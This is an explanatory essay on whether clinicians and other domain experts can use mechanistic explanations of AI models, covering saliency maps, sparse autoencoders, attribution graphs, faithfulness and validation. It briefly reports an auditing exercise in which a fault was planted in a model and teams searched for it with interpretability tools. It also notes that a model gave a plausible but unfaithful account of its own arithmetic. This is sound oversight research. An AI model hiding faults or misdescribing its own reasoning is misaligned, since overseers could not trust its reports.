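# Can domain experts use mechanistic explanations of AI models?

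## What a mechanistic explanation is and what it means for an expert to use one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the calculations, which take shape during training. Nobody can work out what these calculations are just by reading the billions of numbers that training produces. Interpretability is the study of what such models have learned and why they behave as they do.

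Mechanistic interpretability is the part of that field that studies the inside of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Those computations include the model's activations. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer while it processes an input. The survey requires work in mechanistic interpretability to engage with the internals and to support causal claims. In practice, supporting causal claims means that researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect on the output.

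A mechanistic explanation accounts for a model's output in those terms. These explanations are mostly produced by interpretability specialists, researchers trained to analyze the internals of neural networks. A domain expert, such as a radiologist, a pharmacist or a chess master, knows the field in which the model works but has no such training. Whether a domain expert can use a mechanistic explanation depends on the kind of explanation and on what "use" means.

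### One output, four explanations

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort its incoming messages. A patient writes: "I've been on warfarin since my clot last year. My knee is bad this week so I'm taking ibuprofen three times a day." Warfarin slows clotting, ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and the combination is dangerous. The model correctly outputs that the patient should contact a doctor the same day.

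The patient is fictional, but the task comes from a real study. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave two language models 400 patient messages and short case descriptions, and asked whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Nine of the physician-written cases concerned drug interactions, and one of the models, Steerling-8B, caught three of them. A doctor responsible for such a system has good reason to want more than its answer, and the additional information could take four forms.

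The most familiar kind of explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap or highlighting that marks the parts of an input said to have influenced the output most. In a saliency map of the message, "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" are shaded dark, "knee" is shaded faintly, and the other words are unshaded.

The doctor could instead get scores on medical concepts, such as "anticoagulant use" 0.41, "anti-inflammatory painkiller" 0.36 and "bleeding risk" 0.22. The vocabulary is medical because people chose it in advance. Steerling-8B has a built-in layer like this, with a score between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 concepts. Almost all the scores stay near zero on any given message (99.92% of those that Basu and colleagues recorded were below 0.01), so showing only the top few leaves out relatively little.

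A list of active internal features looks similar, but nobody picks the features beforehand. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable pattern. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The doctor might see feature 4127, "blood thinners"; feature 9310, "over-the-counter painkillers"; feature 15022, "doing something several times a day"; and feature 688, which has no clear label. A person or another AI model wrote those labels afterwards by looking at texts that activate each feature. The list can be very long. Basu and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in their study, and on average 1,455 of them were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), far more than the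 method aims for.

The last kind of explanation is a graph of the model's internal steps. Such a graph might show "warfarin" leading to "anticoagulant" and "ibuprofen" leading to "anti-inflammatory", with both of these leading to "bleeding risk" and then to "contact a doctor". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a real graph of this kind for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms fed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and these fed features for further signs of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's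 top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis of a gallbladder problem. This was a textbook case, and the researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Only the graph fully meets Barez and colleagues' two conditions for a mechanistic explanation, and only because someone then intervened in the model. Concept scores and a bare feature list show what is present inside the model, but not whether the model uses it. Feature lists are still usually classed as mechanistic because specialists can test a feature by altering it. Highlighted words are not mechanistic because of how they are produced.

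### How a saliency map works

Most of the controlled studies with doctors and other experts tested heatmaps, so a good deal of the evidence rests on two recipes.

The older one comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. An image classifier gives an image $I$ a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$, for example "pneumonia". If that score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would already show which pixels mattered. In a real network the relation is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

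$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The saliency map shows the absolute values of these entries, arranged in the shape of the image. A colour image has three entries per pixel, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. For text, the method differentiates the score with respect to the numbers that encode each word, then uses some rule to reduce these derivatives to a single value per word.

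Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, starts deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each map $A^k$ records where in the image some visual pattern turned up. The steps are:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score $y^c$ for the class of interest, before the scores become probabilities.
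2. For each feature map, compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell and average over the map's $Z$ cells. This gives the map one weight for the class: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$.
3. Add the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and set every negative value to zero: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.
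4. Stretch the resulting grid over the original image and colour it in.

Step 3 drops the negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that support the class; negative regions probably belong to something else in the image. The grid measured 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, so Grad-CAM produces soft blobs rather than sharp outlines. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, attributes the method's frequent use in that field to how easy the blobs are to look at.

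Both recipes show which parts of the input the output was sensitive to, but not what happened in between. In the triage case, the highlighting of the two dark words could look much the same for three different models. The first combines the two drugs into a bleeding risk, as a pharmacist would. The second flags any message in which warfarin appears beside another drug. The third reacts to each word separately because both often stood near urgent advice in its training text. A doctor would have good reason to trust only the first, but couldn't identify it from the highlighting. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, make the same point about LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that also score the parts of an input. These methods explain a decision by its sensitivity to the input and don't show the internal computation.

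Grad-CAM takes its numbers from inside the network, but it still shows the doctor only a location. Step 3 adds all the maps together, so a doctor who sees a red patch over the left lung can't tell which internal patterns produced it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The review of medical imaging warns that heatmaps may highlight regions that correlate with the labels but are not valid evidence of disease. If the red patch covers such a region, the doctor cannot tell by looking at the map whether the model really relies on that region, which would be useful to know, or whether the model is fine and the map is wrong about it.

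Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two properties at stake. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the people who read it. (A related term, expert alignment, is the degree to which the reasons in an explanation match those an expert in the field would use. An expert will tend to find an aligned explanation plausible, whether or not it is faithful.)

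Lindsey and colleagues give an example of each property without the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't match the graph of the model's internal steps. In the graph, one path estimates the sum at about 92, while another finds only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. A maths teacher would not recognise this as a way to add, but it is the better supported account. The same table feature was active when the model completed the year of a journal citation as 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the year became 1998, as the account predicts. The graph is still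 faithful only to a degree, because it describes a stand-in network that imitates the original imperfectly.

Saliency maps can also be plausible without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. A map that depends on what the model learned ought to change greatly. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the backward pass, hardly changed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photo, and a person who sees that outline is inclined to think that the model recognized the bird.

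*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found, however, that the outcome of these tests depends on the data. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The original experiment is therefore strong evidence that a convincing map can be uninformative, but weaker evidence about which methods to reject.

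An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight was random by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither readers' judgements nor readers' performance should count as evidence of faithfulness. Researchers have to test faithfulness against the model, and since they cannot observe the model's process directly, they use proxies, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls validation an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found,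 and they call for judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task and type of input.

### Five meanings of "use"

The counterexample also shows that whether an explanation helped is too broad a question. An expert might use an explanation to predict what the model will do, make better decisions with the model's help, notice when the model is wrong, correct it, or learn from it. Each of these uses needs a different test.

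| Use | What the doctor does in the triage case | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Guesses what the model would output if the patient took naproxen instead | Share of outputs guessed correctly, with the explanation and without |
| Deciding better | Decides how soon to see the patient, with the model's output on screen | Accuracy of the doctor's decisions, with output plus explanation and with output alone |
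| Noticing errors | Accepts or overrules a mixed batch of right and wrong outputs | Share of wrong outputs overruled, and share of right ones overruled |
| Correcting | Proposes a change so that the model stops missing such messages | Share of errors fixed, with the explanation and without, and number of right outputs spoiled |
| Learning | Sorts new messages some time later, with no model to consult | Accuracy compared with doctors who never saw the explanations |

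Barez and colleagues propose a protocol for testing explanations on people that covers part of this table. In their prediction task, participants see an explanation and forecast the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen before. The score is a difference of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

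If doctors correctly guess 60 of 100 outputs unaided and 75 with the explanation, the explanation scores 0.15, the increase in the share they guess correctly. In an older version of this test, forward simulation, people see only the input and the explanation and guess what the model decided. Prediction comes closest to testing whether the reader has understood the model, but an explanation can help with other uses without helping with prediction. The random highlights would help a doctor decide whether to trust an output while giving them a wholly false idea of what the model responds to.

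The protocol tests correcting with an intervention task, in which people propose fixes based on an explanation and the researchers count how many work. The table adds a count of spoiled outputs, which is needed because a crude enough change will fix some errors while breaking other things. Basu and colleagues counted both fixed errors and spoiled outputs in their triage experiment, but they made the changes using their own methods, and no doctor took part.

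The protocol is less suited to testing whether people notice errors. Its identification task shows people outputs that contain errors and asks for the cause, which is a fair test for someone debugging a model. The doctor at the clinic does not know which outputs are wrong, and the main danger is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. A test for the doctor has to mix right and wrong outputs and score both accepting wrong ones and rejecting right ones, since a doctor who overrules everything would catch every error.

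The protocol has no task that tests whether experts make better decisions. The standard way to test this is a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same kind of case under different conditions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-stage reader study in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from images. It measured their performance and their appropriate reliance, meaning roughly whether people rely on the model when they should. The important comparison in any such study is between decisions made with the explanation and decisions made with the model's output alone, because a good model improves decisions without explaining anything. Many evaluations are less demanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review of clinicians' evaluations,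 uses understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference as its outcomes. A questionnaire can measure most of these without anyone checking whether the clinician was right.

Learning from the model is the most ambitious use, and the protocol omits it too, though Barez and colleagues mention it elsewhere as a reason to do interpretability, because a model trained on chess or Go may have found solutions that its developers did not anticipate. Selvaraju and colleagues had already suggested that the purpose of explanations changes as models improve. While a model is weaker than people, explanations help find its faults. When it is about as good, they help people place the right amount of trust in it, and once it is much stronger, people can learn from them. To measure learning rather than assistance, experts have to be tested after they no longer have access to the model.

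The protocol's remaining task, agreement, tests whether different people interpret an explanation the same way, and scores this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Agreement is more a precondition for the other uses than a use in itself. If three pharmacists take "feature 15022" to mean three different things, a good average score on the other tests would be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues add that an explanation interpretability specialists understand may be opaque to domain experts, and vice versa. An explanation that succeeds with one group therefore still has to be tested with the other.

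### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which explanations, if any, can pass such tests with domain experts. One view is that once specialists have verified an account of a model's internal steps, experts can use it to check the model's reasoning much as they would check a colleague's. A second is that thorough testing of what a model does serves experts better than explanations of single outputs. Basu and colleagues summarise an argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that these explanations offer "false hope" because they do not reliably indicate when the model is wrong. A third view is that explanations will work for experts only if they consist of concepts the experts already use, such as "bleeding risk" or "irregular border". A fourth is that the internals should be left as they are and an AI system should describe them in plain language, so that an expert can read about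 them and ask questions.

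## The case that internal explanations let experts check a model's reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer by sound reasoning or by luck, and people can't tell which from the answer alone. Supporters of internal explanations argue that a doctor who could see the steps a clinic's triage model took would know whether its reasoning was sound, without waiting for it to mishandle a later patient's message.

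*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that several practical problems arise because nobody can say precisely why a generative model makes its choices or occasional mistakes. Organisations keep such models out of some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot put limits on the errors. Lenders cannot use them for mortgage assessments where the law requires explainable decisions. Biologists get better predictions about DNA and proteins, but often without much insight into the biology. Amodei proposes an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would expose a wide range of faults. Developers would try to fix a fault, then scan again to check whether the fix had worked. Amodei bet that this would be possible within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

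Amodei's essay is mostly about specialists who examine a model's internals, whose role is like that of a radiologist who reads an MRI and reports to the treating doctor. It describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. This is some evidence that investigators can find faults with help from the internals, but it leaves open whether domain experts such as doctors or lenders could.

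Fazl Barez, first author of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives domain experts the central role in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026. In one example, a general practitioner asks a model why it advised against surgery for a 72-year-old. The raw finding might be that two numbered neurons in layer 15 were responsible, which is useless to the doctor. Barez wants a system that translates this finding into an explanation that the patient's age activated a learned association between age and risk, which outweighed the strong vital signs. The doctor could then disagree and tell the system to reduce the influence of age.

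The doctor would work with the model through two other AI systems. An "investigator" model answers questions about the first model's activations. It learns from cases where researchers already know the answer, for example because they instructed the first model to respond as Harry Potter. An agent turns the doctor's questions and complaints into technical operations, such as locating the components responsible, choosing a way to edit them and checking for side effects. The agenda's eight research questions cover this pipeline, from forming a hypothesis about the model to making sure a correction lasts.

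Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps the expert catch errors. Barez proposes planting errors in a model and comparing the share that experts find when given the explanation, no explanation, the model's own written account or a saliency map. The test would also count the correct outputs that experts wrongly flag. Barez had not yet built the system to be tested, and the agenda contains no results from experts.

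One of Barez's examples shows that the value of an explanation depends on the doctor's knowledge. A patient has a cough, is short of breath and has just taken a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and the explanation shows that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis, which the model missed. Many physicians would worry about a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung that is more likely after a long flight. The explanation is still useful because it shows that the flight did not affect the model's answer, but the doctor has to know that the flight raises the risk of a clot. Steering the model towards jet lag could make it more dangerous.

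Amodei and Barez also differ over what to do with a finding. Barez would change the model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether, for example, hair colour influences the decision. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test set and advises great caution about training production models on its results, because it would then stop being an independent check. Barez also plans to test the corrected model on varied patients and general benchmarks, and those tests would have to provide most of the evidence that the correction worked.

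### How researchers find and label features

Both proposals need parts of a model that a person can interpret. Most single neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It spreads each concept over many neurons, so a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition, and they use sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

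O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, describe the standard design. Take an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers. The SAE's encoder converts it into a much longer list of $M$ feature strengths:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ give every feature a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets the low scores to zero. In the version that O'Neill and colleagues used, each feature has its own learned threshold. If "blood thinners" scores 3.0 and "pregnancy" scores 0.2, and both thresholds are 0.5, only "blood thinners" stays active. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from what is left:

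$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the active directions plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

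The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the activation. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the feature strengths instead, which also makes the strengths too small.

This loss rewards a good reconstruction from few parts, whether or not the parts match medical concepts and whether or not the model uses them. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) insist that these are separate questions that need separate evidence.

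O'Neill and colleagues then label the features. For each feature, they collect texts that activate it weakly, moderately and strongly, mark the words where it is most active, and list the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A language model uses this material to write a short description. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to guess which texts in a new mixture will activate the feature.

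A label is therefore a hypothesis. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. A better test uses passages that are closely related to the label but fall outside it. For example, a feature labelled "blood thinners" should stay inactive on a passage about blood pressure tablets. If it activates, "heart drugs" may be a better name.

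### How an attribution graph links features

A list of features does not show how one led to another. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a stand-in for part of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between words, and a step called an MLP, which processes the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder". An SAE rebuilds its own input. A transcoder reads the model's state at one layer and predicts what the MLPs there and further on will output, so its features take over a piece of the computation. If $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is:

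$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. With it, the researchers make a graph for one prompt in four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the active features. Add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. On this prompt, the stand-in now gives exactly the model's output.
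2. Calculate a link from each feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. A source with strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input.
3. Prune the graph. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain.
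4. Label the remaining features and gather those with similar roles into boxes. Ameisen and colleagues did both by hand, because they found human labels more reliable and no automatic grouping adequate.

The result describes the stand-in, so each link is still only a hypothesis about the real model. Researchers test it by changing a feature in the real model and watching what follows. If $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the feature's direction, the edit to an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is:

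$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (a_s' - a_s)\,\mathbf{d}_s$$

Ablation sets the new strength $a_s'$ to zero. Steering raises it, or pushes it below zero to suppress the feature more strongly than ablation does. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California features, the answer became "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair, although an edit can sometimes work through a route the model does not normally use.

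Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings. In a joint review that opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report that graphs of smaller open models generally make sense, though some parts are unreadable or missing. In many cases the error nodes block the tracing altogether. The original graphs also show what information moved between words but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A more basic limit for anyone checking a model is that each graph covers only one prompt. The researchers in the joint review compare a graph to an execution trace, since it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. A doctor's approval of the graph for one patient therefore doesn't extend to the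 method the model uses for the next.

### The preeclampsia case

The pregnancy example comes closest to demonstrating that internal explanations let experts check a model's reasoning. The full prompt described a pregnant woman with pain under her right ribs, blood pressure of 162/98, nausea, and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model's two likely suggestions were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia.

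Of the patient's findings, pregnancy contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver enzymes contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active, which fits the model's switch to a gallbladder symptom when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features. The suppression also switched off the features for preeclampsia's associated symptoms, so the test supported the path from diagnosis to answer.

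A physician could check much of this without knowing what a transcoder is. They could judge whether these are the right findings, whether preeclampsia is the right leading diagnosis, and whether a gallbladder problem is a reasonable alternative. They could also object to details. Pain under the right ribs and abnormal liver enzymes can be signs of severe preeclampsia, so a physician might ask why they counted for so little. And protein in the urine is a test result, so it makes little sense to ask a patient whether she is "experiencing" it.

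The physician would have to take the labels on trust. Lindsey and colleagues grouped several kinds of feature under "preeclampsia". Some respond to the word, some to the symptoms and others to any discussion of the condition. Only an interpretability specialist could judge whether these features belong together, whether the pruning removed a path that mattered, how much of the computation the error nodes account for, and whether the suppression was strong enough to put the model into an abnormal state.

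Another case from Lindsey and colleagues is a harder test of whether experts can tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. A 45-year-old man has been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. The model suggests asking about chest pain, which the researchers consider an excellent question because it helps separate heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness feed the heart failure features, as they should. But the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, and it is unclear what activated them. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. They add that the model often seems to follow many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. Even with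 the graph, there may be no clear answer to whether such a response came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. A doctor in a clinic lacks the training and the time, so a specialist or an automated system like Barez's would have to summarize the graph first.

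### Features in clinical terms

That preparation would be easier if the features already matched clinical concepts. An SAE trained on general text uses most of its limited dictionary for common patterns. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained SAEs of the same size on medical text alone, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 models. These explained up to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose SAEs did, and they produced features with labels such as "infectious mononucleosis". But 183,000 of the roughly 195,000 training examples were questions from medical entrance exams, so the features may fit exam questions better than a patient's message about a bad knee.

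Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, did something similar for chest X-rays. Their SAE has 8,192 features, of which about 16 are active on a given image, few enough for a radiologist to read. MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, labelled each feature based on the images that activated it most. It then used the label to pick out other images that activated the feature from a set in which half did, so guessing would score 50%. Twenty-one distinct labels for SAE features scored 70% or more, with the best at 82%, compared with two for the original model's raw units. A radiologist would recognise the vocabulary but might struggle to tell the features apart, because four of the 21 labels describe fluid around the right lung with small variations, and two describe a normal X-ray. MedGemma both wrote and graded the labels, and Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts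 still need to validate them.

*Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to scans, reports and laboratory data, describes a related problem called feature splitting. Standard SAEs of its type tend to produce many narrow features and miss the broader concepts that organise clinical knowledge. For example, a doctor might get features for five variants of pneumonia but none for infection.

Retraining an SAE may also change the features it finds. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs on a model of electronic health records and found that only 21% of features recurred when they repeated the training from a different random starting point. They advise treating individual features as illustrative. A hospital that taught its staff what the features mean might have to teach them a new set after retraining the SAE.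 Features were also harder to name in deeper layers. At the first layer, nearly half responded to a single type of entry in the record, while at layer 6 a typical feature covered about 30 types from several clinical categories.

Some researchers have begun to involve clinicians. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAE features in medical search, five clinicians working with the health-technology company Doctolib reviewed the interpretations of the features. Such a review can establish whether the labels make sense to clinicians, which is a less demanding standard than Barez's test of whether clinicians catch more errors.

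### What the position assumes

The need for readable labels is the easiest of the position's assumptions to satisfy, at least in medicine, where language models can already write labels in the right vocabulary. But readable labels make it more important that the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. An obstetrician would find a graph leading from pregnancy and high blood pressure to preeclampsia equally plausible whether or not the model reasoned that way. Domain knowledge can help experts spot bad reasoning in a faithful explanation, but interpretability specialists still have to test whether the explanation is faithful.

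The position also depends on experts acting on what the explanations show them. The doctor has to read the explanation during a working day, find the one doubtful step among several sensible ones, and overrule an answer that may look right. Barez acknowledges that explanations could give people false confidence, and warns that experts in a study may say they are satisfied with an explanation that did not help them. Lindsey and colleagues present their medical cases as a proof of concept, and no physicians used the graphs to judge the model's answers.

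## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

A physician who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful might do better to ask how often the model is right, and for which patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue for this in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They wrote about heatmaps and similar explanations of single outputs, so their case needs some adapting before it applies to features and graphs.

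### The "false hope" argument

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out the argument and replies to it. The argument starts from the fact that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output but not which feature there mattered, so the doctor has to supply the reason. People tend to confirm what they already believe, and a doctor who sees cloudy tissue under a red patch on a lung X-ray will probably assume that the model responded to it. If the model responded to something else, or the heatmap misrepresents what influenced it, the doctor becomes more confident of understanding the model without understanding it any better.

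Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation rather than explanations. Developers would test a model on as many different populations as possible, and show that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the harm. Explanations would still help developers look for patterns across many cases.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the gap between knowing which inputs a model used and knowing why it used them depends on the data. Unlike a pixel, a glucose level in a health record has a meaning by itself, so a doctor can judge whether it should have mattered. A graph of the model's internal steps narrows the gap further. In the pregnancy case, the graph labeled the intermediate step as preeclampsia, so a physician would not have to guess it. But the physician would still read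 their own idea of preeclampsia into the label on a group of features. The worry that readers supply their own meaning therefore applies to mechanistic explanations too, even if the complaint about showing only which inputs were used does not.

Evidence that explanations help is also scarce. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* found that few studies had shown measurable gains such as better patient outcomes.

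### The comparison with drugs

Ghassemi and colleagues point out that doctors already use drugs whose mechanism nobody has worked out. Lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe for bipolar disorder, is one example. Randomised trials justify using such drugs, because chance decides who gets the treatment and a difference in outcomes can therefore be put down to the drug.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, had already drawn this parallel. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, summarises London's reasoning that medicine and deep learning both produce powerful tools before anyone understands the causes involved, and that explanations built on incomplete knowledge often mislead. London would judge a model by patient outcomes, preferably in a randomised trial. Grote commends this focus because a more accurate diagnosis does not always improve health.

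The comparison with drug trials weakens when a model moves to a new hospital. Grote argues that a drug's effects often carry over from a trial to ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups, though some philosophers dispute this. A model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the patients or the way staff label data are different. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

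Such failures support testing on site at least as much as they support explanations. A trial run at the hospital would have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand, which nobody could have learned about from the model's internals. But these failures also make validation more expensive than the comparison with drugs suggests. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a hospital may have to retest a model whenever it buys a new scanner or the developer updates the model.

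Another objection comes from Cinà and colleagues, who call the analogy "misguided" because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because someone has to control the ways the machines can fail. That is true, but most clinicians could not explain how a CT scanner works, as Grote notes, and they still use its images. The X-ray example mainly supports teaching users when a model fails, which testing can reveal.

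Holm objects that validation alone doesn't let a doctor and patient properly decide together. Suppose a model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. A doctor who knows only that the model is accurate can't tell her why this is better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for other kinds of decision. Trial data could fill some of the gap here by showing how women with similar tumours fared after each treatment. But if she were given an unfaithful explanation, she would be consenting to surgery for a false reason. Holm answers that an explanation can simplify and still explain, as the ideal gas law does, though explanation methods have yet to meet the standard of validated scientific models.

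### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the distrust of explanations but concludes instead that developers should build models that people can read directly. Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model and would make the model unnecessary. This conclusion is too strong, since an explanation can leave things out without being false.

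Rudin's examples are more persuasive. In one, heatmaps of the same photo look essentially alike whether they show the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute". In another, a model uses people's age and criminal history to predict whether they will be arrested again. A second model, meant to explain the first, could match its predictions by using race, because race correlates with age and criminal history. The explanation would then be false for nearly every prediction the second model matched.

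Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS for such predictions, and it takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm called CORELS learned the following model from Florida data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
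4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

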